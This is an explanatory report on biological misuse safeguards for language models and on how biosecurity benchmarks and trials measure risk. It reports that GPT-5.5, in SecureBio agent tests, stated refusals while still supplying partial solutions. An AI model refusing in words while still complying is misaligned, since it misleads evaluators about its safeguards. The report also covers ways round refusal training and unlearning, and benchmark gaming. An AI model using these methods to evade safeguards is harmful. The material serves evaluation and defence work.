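# Biological misuse safeguards for public language models, and how risk scores could set their strength

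## Why do public language models need biological safeguards, and what kinds are there?

Biological misuse safeguards are meant to keep people from using AI systems to make or spread biological weapons. Large language models are the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text and can answer questions, write and plan. Few of them specialise in biology. But they still learn it, because their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of virology and genetic engineering, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay by Claude's maker, Anthropic. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentioned biological risk.

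### Hosted models, open weights and dual use

How much a developer can do about misuse depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can filter, log or cut off use at any point. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and run or modify the model themselves, and the developer no longer sees what they do with it. Both kinds count as public models if people can use them without individual vetting. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by a US policy panel called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, gives downloadable models as one reason why even hardened guardrails on commercial systems are not enough.

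Most of the biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm is dual-use, meaning that it also serves legitimate research, so a model without it would be less useful to scientists. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine. A study of how a virus disables the immune system can help scientists weaken the virus or keep it dangerous. Both examples come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its own service. According to the report, a request in a highly technical field seldom reveals the person's intent, and people who are openly malicious are mostly amateurs.

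Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had. A model that only repeats what any search engine would have found provides no uplift, so it doesn't improve an attacker's chances. Researchers usually use the internet as the comparison. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, define uplift as performing better "than with internet-only resources".

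Anthropic made such a measurement in its planning trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that people with the 2025 Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The gap between the groups is the uplift in writing plans. Whether that uplift carries over to laboratory work is a separate question that is much harder to answer.

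### From an idea to an attack

A biological weapon generally consists of an agent, such as a bacterium, virus or toxin, and a means of delivering it (Último Segundo, *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas*, 2026). To carry out an attack, a person has to plan, obtain materials, make the agent and release it. Because a language model produces text, it can help much more with some of these stages than with others.

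A language model is best suited to the planning stage, because planning is work with text. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a good model can sort through it for a user. The trials above tested this stage directly.

A language model cannot supply physical materials, but it can advise on suppliers and draft the paperwork. People already seek this kind of help outside biology. Anthropic caught a Russia-based user who had Claude draft purchasing documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, and each request looked mundane when read alone. Materials have also become easier to get, for reasons that have little to do with language models. Synthetic DNA costs less than it used to, and standard kits and equipment are easy to buy.

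People argue most about the stage of making the agent. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written protocols leave out, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has gone far enough. The traditional reassurance is that a beginner with a chatbot still lacks this knowledge. Anthropic responds that a model, unlike a web page, can respond when something goes wrong halfway through. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' biological abilities, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience was never much of a defence, and a model could add to the risk without teaching much laboratory technique.

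Releasing the agent is again a physical task. A text model can offer advice, but the attacker still needs working equipment and a way to reach the target.

### Who might try

Developers have worried most about the lone novice, someone with a basic science education and no laboratory career. Such a person has the most to learn from a model but is also the most likely to fail at the laboratory work, whatever the model tells them. A trained individual can already do that work, may have legitimate access to materials, and would want help mainly outside their own speciality.

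A funded group can buy equipment and recruit people with the skills it lacks. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sarin is a chemical weapon, so the case is an analogy for biological misuse, but several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* mentioned it. The fear is that AI tools would lower the barriers for a group like that.

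States have their own scientists and laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Some state-linked researchers are still interested in public models. Anthropic describes five cases of working scientists, most with ties to state institutions or state funding, who used Claude from regions where the company offers no service. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

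Two of the five were redesigning or cataloguing toxins, and Anthropic's biological filter let most of that work through by design. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these were experts studying new molecules with plausible medical uses. A safeguard aimed at one kind of actor may do very little about another, even if its developer describes it as strong.

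### Precaution without an attack

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a biological attack enabled by a language model. An Último Segundo article from the end of November still described AI-aided biological weapons as a future possibility. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, speaking to The Irish Times, forecast a possible "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year".

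There are now reported cases of people using chatbots to prepare bombings. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the main suspect in the May 2025 bombing of a California fertility clinic had researched explosives with a chatbot, and that a soldier who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas that January had used ChatGPT in his planning. The closest case in biology is an allegation involving a single victim. A man suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claims that the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him and discussed a toxic plant with her. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* notes that prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case for insufficient evidence.

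Some violent people do consult chatbots, but none is known to have carried out a biological attack with one. This is only limited reassurance, because biological attacks were rare long before chatbots existed, and we would expect a few years without an attack even if the risk had risen somewhat.

Specialists do not agree on how far the risk has risen. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the US think tank RAND, claimed that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. More than a year later, Steph Guerra, also of RAND, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The Irish Times that there was no scientific consensus on the level of risk. Researchers cannot settle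 the question by direct experiment, because nobody can responsibly have a volunteer build a weapon to see whether a model helps.

Developers therefore had to choose their safeguards without knowing the answer. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to hold back certain models until it had measures capable of containing them. It first acted on this pledge in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including improved filters and better defences against theft of the weights. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry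 out tasks for its user. Each company was applying a capability threshold from its own voluntary policy.

The concern has since widened from novices, the subject of the May 2025 decision, to include sophisticated users. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, with limits on a much broader range of dual-use biology.

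### The classes of safeguard

On 30 July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*. The taxonomy covers deliberate, large-scale misuse. It sorts the available measures into five classes and lists each measure's purpose and known weaknesses.

The first class, capability limitation, is meant to leave the model without dangerous knowledge. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text, using keyword lists or automated classifiers. Dual use makes it hard to remove everything harmful without damaging the model's grasp of ordinary biology, and a model may still infer the missing information from harmless material. "Unlearning" removes knowledge after training instead, but the Forum warns that people can sometimes reverse it with modest effort. One experimental proposal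 is to teach the model plausible falsehoods about dangerous procedures, though this might also mislead honest researchers.

Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge, so that the model itself declines to answer or answers only in part. Developers train it on examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Because the model still has the knowledge, cleverly written prompts can sometimes get round this training, and further training can undo it.

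Detection and intervention safeguards operate outside the model. Real-time classifiers check each prompt and answer and estimate how likely it is to contain something harmful. They also produce false positives, blocking some harmless scientific questions. Slower monitoring tracks an account's behaviour over time and can detect patterns that no single message reveals. The Forum also includes the provider's response to misuse in this category, which for a hosted model can mean blocking an answer, closing an account or passing information to the authorities. These responses don't always stop misuse for good. Anthropic found that one operator it had banned was back within days.

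Access control determines who can use a model and which of its capabilities are available to them. A developer might release a model in stages, block users in sanctioned countries or check identities. In July 2025 the Forum listed identity checks as experimental or proposed. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted access programmes that give vetted users fuller capabilities, so this part of the taxonomy quickly became outdated.

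The last class, supporting ecosystem mitigations, covers ways developers can strengthen defences that other people run. For example, DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying, and laboratories can vet their staff. AI developers help by sharing what they learn about misuse.

The Forum recommends combining classes of safeguards because each class sometimes fails. Suppose two safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both, but if both miss the same requests, the second safeguard adds nothing. The benefit of layering therefore depends more on how different the safeguards are than on how many there are.

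The Forum also divides safeguards by level: model-level measures change the weights, system-level measures surround the running model, and societal measures operate outside both. This division matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model-level measures but not the system-level ones. The last column below is an inference from that division, and the Forum did not test it.

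| Where the safeguard acts | Examples | Level | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and knowledge | Data filtering, unlearning | Model | Partly works: missing knowledge stays missing until someone restores it |
| The model's behaviour | Refusal training | Model | Weak: it comes with the file, but further training can remove it |
| Prompts and answers | Real-time classifiers | System | Works only if whoever runs the model installs them |
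| Who may use the model | Identity checks, staged release | System | Stops working once copies circulate |
| Response to detected misuse | Account bans, reports to authorities | System | Mostly gone: the developer sees no use and has no account to close |
| The world outside the model | DNA order screening, staff vetting | Societal | Still works |

The safeguard in the bottom row does not depend on how someone obtained the model, so its gaps matter. When the Forum wrote, no law required DNA companies to screen their orders, and some did not. According to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations.

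## What do biosecurity risk scores measure?

Developers deciding how strong their safeguards should be can draw on many risk scores, but these scores measure different things. Some measure what a model knows or can do, others measure what it will provide when asked, and a few are meant to estimate how much harm could follow. People call all of these "risk", yet the same model can score high on one and low on another. For example, a weak model that answers every request provides more than a very capable model that refuses nearly every dangerous one, though most of what the weak model provides is useless.

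Harm also depends on who the attacker is and which agent they use. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, therefore held that any claim that AI raises biological risk needs a threat model (an account of how the misuse would happen) and a robust way to test it. The review found the existing studies immature and often speculative. It also concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but we can't assume the same of today's much stronger models.

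The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several ways of gathering evidence. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people try to get past a model's safeguards. Controlled studies, such as Anthropic's planning trials, measure uplift. Benchmarks are the easiest to repeat and compare, so they supply many of the published scores. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

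### What a model knows

The best-known capability score comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Many of the questions depend on visual and tacit knowledge. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but excluded overtly hazardous material. The test therefore measures skills that an attacker might need, but not whether the model could plan an attack.

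Ho and Berg report that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-fields. The scoring partly explains this low average. A question can have several correct answers, and test-takers earn credit only if they pick all of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that each question lists five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, that person gets the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). Someone who is right about 88% of the statements scores 53%, so a fairly modest gain in knowledge can more than double a score.

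Models now score well above the expert baseline. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as the experts. TakeoverBench lists a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 48%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. It was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test.

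Ho and Berg point out that a low score on a benchmark like VCT is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, since it can't solve the problems even on paper. A high score is ambiguous, because benchmarks almost always leave out complications that real work involves. Ho and Berg still considered VCT much more informative than its rivals, because it is hard and aims to test practical knowledge. Only trials with human participants can show whether a model's knowledge helps anyone in the laboratory.

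One of those rivals, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is now mostly of historical interest. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, and its designers meant it partly to aid "unlearning". OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, so a model could answer them correctly and still be little help when an experiment failed.

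### When refusals get into the score

A capability test is supposed to measure what a model can do, but refusals also affect the score. If a refused question counts as wrong, a model that refuses often can score low even when it could have answered correctly. SecureBio therefore also calculates refusal-corrected scores, which use only the questions that a model answered.

Excluding refused questions from the score can make models hard to compare. On SecureBio's test about especially worrying human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and did better on the ones it answered. That higher score doesn't show how well it would do on the whole test, because the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

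A refusal can also make a model look safer than it is. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 tasks in which it worked as an agent, taking several steps with software tools. The model often stated that it would not help and then supplied part of the solution anyway, sometimes in the form of a suggested alternative. On one task it made a refusal statement in every single run and still earned points. Someone who had merely counted refusals would have recorded a perfect safeguard. (OpenAI had switched off its external biological filter for these tests, so the results describe the model and not the finished product.)

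Newer refusal benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (2026) and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) include legitimate requests as well as dangerous ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. But even an accurate refusal rate may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model's output is.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models with requests for protein sequences, chosen because a reader can't tell by eye whether a sequence describes a working protein. Software then estimated whether each sequence resembled a real protein and whether it might be toxic. The paper's functional-risk measure is the share of all requests, including those the model refused, that produced an output passing every check.

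The researchers compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). Refusal rate had practically no relation to functional risk (rho = −0.05). Rho was 0.82 between functional risk and generation capability, which they measured by how often a model produced a sequence of valid length.

The correlation of −0.05 combines two patterns that nearly cancel out. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests, and all five had functional-risk rates of 1.1% or less. Refusal works at that extreme because a model that almost never answers provides almost no information. The researchers call this a ceiling effect, because the five models cluster near the maximum refusal rate. Among the other 27 models, the correlation was +0.47, so models that refused more tended to have *higher* functional risk.

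The link between refusal and risk is probably due to confounding by capability, a third factor that drives both, so it doesn't show that refusing makes a model dangerous. Models that refused some requests were, on average, better at generating sequences than models that refused hardly any. Each refusal removed one possible output, but the stronger models' remaining answers passed the checks often enough to outweigh that. When Quan and colleagues adjusted for refusal rate, capability still predicted functional risk about as strongly as before.

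Some of the strong correlation with capability is built into the measures. Producing a sequence of valid length is one of the checks, so a model that seldom does so can't have a high functional-risk rate. The capability figure also reflects refusals, since a model that refuses produces no sequence. A cleaner test would measure capability with a separate exam.

The researchers also describe their measure as a computational proxy, so passing the checks does not establish that anyone could make the protein or that it would work. Even with these limits, near-total refusal goes with very low functional risk, but a developer can't use lower refusal rates to judge how dangerous a model's output is.

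### From a threat model to a grade

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) starts from what an attacker would have to do, while VCT starts from laboratory skills and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* from protein sequences. The US research firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group published B3 in December 2025. Brent and McKelvey had called for benchmarks of this kind earlier that year, because a list of unconnected questions can't show whether a model could guide someone through the key steps.

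*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model. The team worked with ten specialists to divide a bacterial attack into nine broad categories, from the decision to seek a weapon to the avoidance of detection, and then into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Several categories have little to do with biology, because an attacker also needs to choose a target and stay hidden. The team restricted the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

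Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task, 2,991 in total. Non-specialists were included because novices ask different questions from experts. The team then removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that were easy to answer without AI, which left 1,361.

To turn the questions into prompts, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidates from online prompt-writing, red-teaming and existing benchmarks, and cut them to 1,010. They kept a prompt only if ordinary search tools could not easily answer it, either because the information might not be online at all or because a person would need several hours to find it. This filter is B3's indirect way of measuring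 uplift, since nobody attempted a task with the answers. Saving someone several hours of searching is also a much smaller uplift than supplying information they could never have found.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on one open-source model. The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts, and the researchers withheld its name because it refused so few. They had worded the prompts to keep refusals low so that they would have answers to grade, so the 8.1% figure does not estimate how often the model refuses ordinary users.

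Fifteen specialists graded the 942 usable answers. They rated accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10, novelty from 0 to 5, and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer from 0 to 100. (The team calls the hazard scale "response safety", although a higher number means more danger.) For each answer, the team took the median rating, discarded any rating that differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale, and took the median again. This removes mistakes, but it would also remove the rating of a lone specialist who noticed a danger that the others had missed. Ackerman and colleagues report that discarding these ratings changed the medians by less than 2%.

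The team then combined the ratings into one risk score per answer. The published formula is:

Risk score = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × hazard) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

The score falls if users would probably reject the answer and rises if the answer is novel. A final weight lowers it if the model refuses often. The formula very likely contains a misprint. As printed, it would give an answer with top marks for hazard, accuracy and completeness a score of 2,500 before the weights, while the team's thresholds for concern are 55 and 70. If we add the last two parts instead of multiplying them, the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the model's average ratings give about 34.5 before any weights, close to the reported average of 32.8.

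The lower threshold is for a risk-averse user and the higher for a risk-tolerant one. For accuracy, completeness and hazard, the equivalent thresholds are 6 and 8.

| What the answer had to exceed | Share over the risk-averse threshold | Share over the risk-tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Either hazard, or accuracy and completeness together | 47.6% | 14.3% |
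| Hazard, accuracy and completeness together | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Weighted risk score | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The team treats the "either" row as an upper bound on the risk and the row requiring all three as a lower bound. At the risk-averse threshold, these bounds are 47.6% and 10.0%. Most of the gap comes from answers that were accurate and complete but that the graders did not consider hazardous. The table implies that about 40% of answers were both accurate and complete, and the graders considered only a quarter of those hazardous. Readers who trust the graders' judgment of hazard will favor the 10% figure, while those who suspect that an accurate and complete reply to an attacker's question is dangerous regardless of that judgment will favor a figure nearer 48%.

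A letter grade hides this disagreement. The model received a B+ overall at the risk-averse threshold and an A− at the risk-tolerant one, and the team judged the risk relatively low. The grades also don't match the paper's conversion table, where the column headings appear to be swapped. Under the printed headings, the three risk-averse grades that make up the B+ change from C, A and A to F, B and B, even though the answers are the same. Anyone using such a grade to set safeguards would need to know how the conversion works.

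Based on the pilot, Ackerman and colleagues also recommend that developers raise the refusal rate and use the 124 highest-scoring items to find the topics that most need attention. They suggest rerunning the benchmark before each release and applying a rule, such as withholding the model if its risk-averse grade falls to C. Because scores were similar across the nine categories, they conclude that this model needs general improvement more than a fix for one kind of question.

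Tracing a bad score back to a task is useful, and a single exam mark doesn't allow it. But the pilot's category results are weak evidence for setting priorities. On the weighted score, the share of answers over the risk-averse threshold ranged from about 3% in one category to 19% in another, which isn't obviously "similar", and the smallest categories contained very few answers. Some of the figures also conflict. At least 76% of answers passed the "either" test in every category, which is impossible if the overall figure is 47.6%, and 124 items would be 13% of the 942 answers, not 10%.

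The threat model also has limits. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who designs such benchmarks has planned a biological attack, so designers have to reason from past cases. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a rival framework, criticises B3's approach for focusing on tasks without a rubric for how a misuse attempt escalates. B3 covers only bacteria, VCT covers only viruses, and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* concerns toxins, so it makes no sense to compare or average their scores.

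### How much harm could follow

None of these instruments estimates the size of the harm. B3's hazard rating comes closest, but it is a specialist's impression of a piece of text. Analysts have gone further in grading biological design tools, which are specialised software for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a pathogen will behave. Their grading is a useful comparison, although these tools are not general language models.

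The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, produced by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, identified 1,131 tools in eight categories and graded 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). Each tool's composite grade reflected its misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as Red, indicating high concern, and 15 as Amber, which called for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

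Unlike VCT, the index takes a tool's availability into account. A hosted model behind filters and an open-weight model can have the same VCT score, but the index would grade them differently. However, a composite grade can hide why a tool scored badly. A moderately capable, freely available tool might get a similar grade to a very powerful one that few people can obtain, although the sensible responses would be different.

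Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens because the index doesn't disclose which 57 tools it graded (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). The index also dates quickly. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a continuously updated successor. It will include a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, though RAND stresses that the calculator will not be a safety certificate.

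ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool for artificial intelligence enabled biological design* describes a separate RAND tool that comes closer to measuring harm. The tool scores the severity of a biological modification on one axis and the skill it takes on another.

### What an average can hide

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, and graders rate the hazard of every answer from 0 to 10. All of Model A's answers get a 3. Nine of Model B's answers get a 2 and the last gets a 10. Model A averages 3.0 and Model B averages 2.8, so Model B is safer by this measure, even though only Model B gave a clearly dangerous answer.

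Counting the answers above a threshold of 8 works better, since Model B has one and Model A has none. But if the same answer were among 1,000 harmless ones, the share above the threshold would be 0.1%, which would earn an A under either reading of B3's conversion table. The B3 pilot had a milder version of this problem. Its average risk score of 32.8 was far below both thresholds, but a small share of answers exceeded the higher one. The list of those answers is more useful than the average to a developer choosing what to block.

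Answers can also be dangerous in combination. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions but correctly answers the 25% that together explain how to complete one weapons-related task. That model would be a serious risk despite its low overall score.

Averaging can also overstate the risk. If an attack requires five steps and a model is excellent at four of them, its average will be high even though the attacker may be stuck on the fifth. The weakest step matters most when every step must succeed, but if an attacker can choose among several routes, the strongest route matters most. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, recommends tasks that correspond to successive steps of one pathway, so that evaluators can judge the pathway as a whole. They can't do this with an average over unrelated questions. Averaging also gives a model twenty marks for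 one improvement if twenty questions depend on the same skill.

### Full marks, leaked questions and weak testing

Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of biology were saturated by mid-2025, meaning that every good model got nearly everything right and the tests were no longer informative. VCT was the exception among the most common tests. At 52%, scores on it can still rise, but the best models have already outscored all the experts who took it. If a later model scores 70%, there will be no comparable human score, and it will be hard to say what the increase means for misuse.

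Contamination is a different problem, in which a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data and the model may do well from memory. VCT's questions are meant to have answers that are not on the internet. Ackerman and colleagues claim that developers can't train models on B3, because it has no published answer key. That protects against a model memorising correct answers, but they also suggest using the highest-scoring items for further training and then running the same benchmark again before release. A model could learn to refuse those particular prompts and get a better grade without becoming safer on questions it has not seen. Developers would need to keep back a separate set of questions for the second test.

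Scores can also be too low because testers failed to bring out what the model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. The model may have had no tools, too little time or poor instructions. Ho and Berg complain that companies often do not disclose how hard they tried. In SecureBio's agent tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes made trivial programming errors, such as wrong indentation, while reasoning well about biology. A slightly better software set-up might have raised its score without new biological knowledge.

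Tools matter even more as models start to use specialised biological software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that plan, remember and use outside tools to complete complex workflows. Testing the language model or the design tool alone can miss what the two do together. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) is an early attempt to measure the combination, on the grounds that knowledge tests leave it out. Under-elicitation also weakens the asymmetry that Ho and Berg described, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model at least the tools and effort that a determined user would.

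## Do high scores mean real help in the laboratory?

Models now outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions, but that doesn't necessarily make them good laboratory assistants. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much models help novices, using roughly the same generation of models. In one, novices answered biology questions on a computer, and those with models did far better than those with only the internet. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory, and the group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, although too few people finished to draw a firm conclusion.

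### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory study in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in results probably comes from the models.

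The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The participants also had a warm-up task in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

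The group with models could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and others, all without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

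| Task | Completed with models | Completed with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (final task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. Cell culture came closest, and the group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups.

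Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few people who start well can therefore raise the group's completion rate on every step of a task.

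### What the numbers rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have changed the result. If two of the five who succeeded with the internet alone had failed, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79, and the main result would have favoured the models. The 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completion by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

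The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The team had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. At the actual completion rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Nearly two in three such trials would miss a real doubling, so a null result is weak evidence that the models had no effect.

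The researchers also pooled all five tasks, but they did so after seeing how few people had finished, so this analysis carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. They estimated that a novice with models is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a "typical" task of this kind as one without them. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.

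At the bottom of the range, the models would make success about a quarter less likely, perhaps by misleading people. At the top, about one novice in four could complete a task with the models' help that one in ten could do alone. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at least a little, but a low probability that they help a great deal, such as by making success five times as likely. Some forecasts of harm depend on effects that large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

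Many specialists were surprised that the models didn't help more. Before the result came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. The pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the forecast ratio is still just possible. The forecast rates are much harder to defend, because they implied that about 21 people with models would finish and only four did.

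### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

A lack of tacit knowledge may explain the low completion rates, but the evidence is mixed. Two findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. People who used the models more also did no better at cell culture than people who used them less. However, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the team had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge.

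Cloning was much harder, and it began with work that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A good model should be able to help with that. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check whether the models had helped.

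Sixty people in the group with models requested materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

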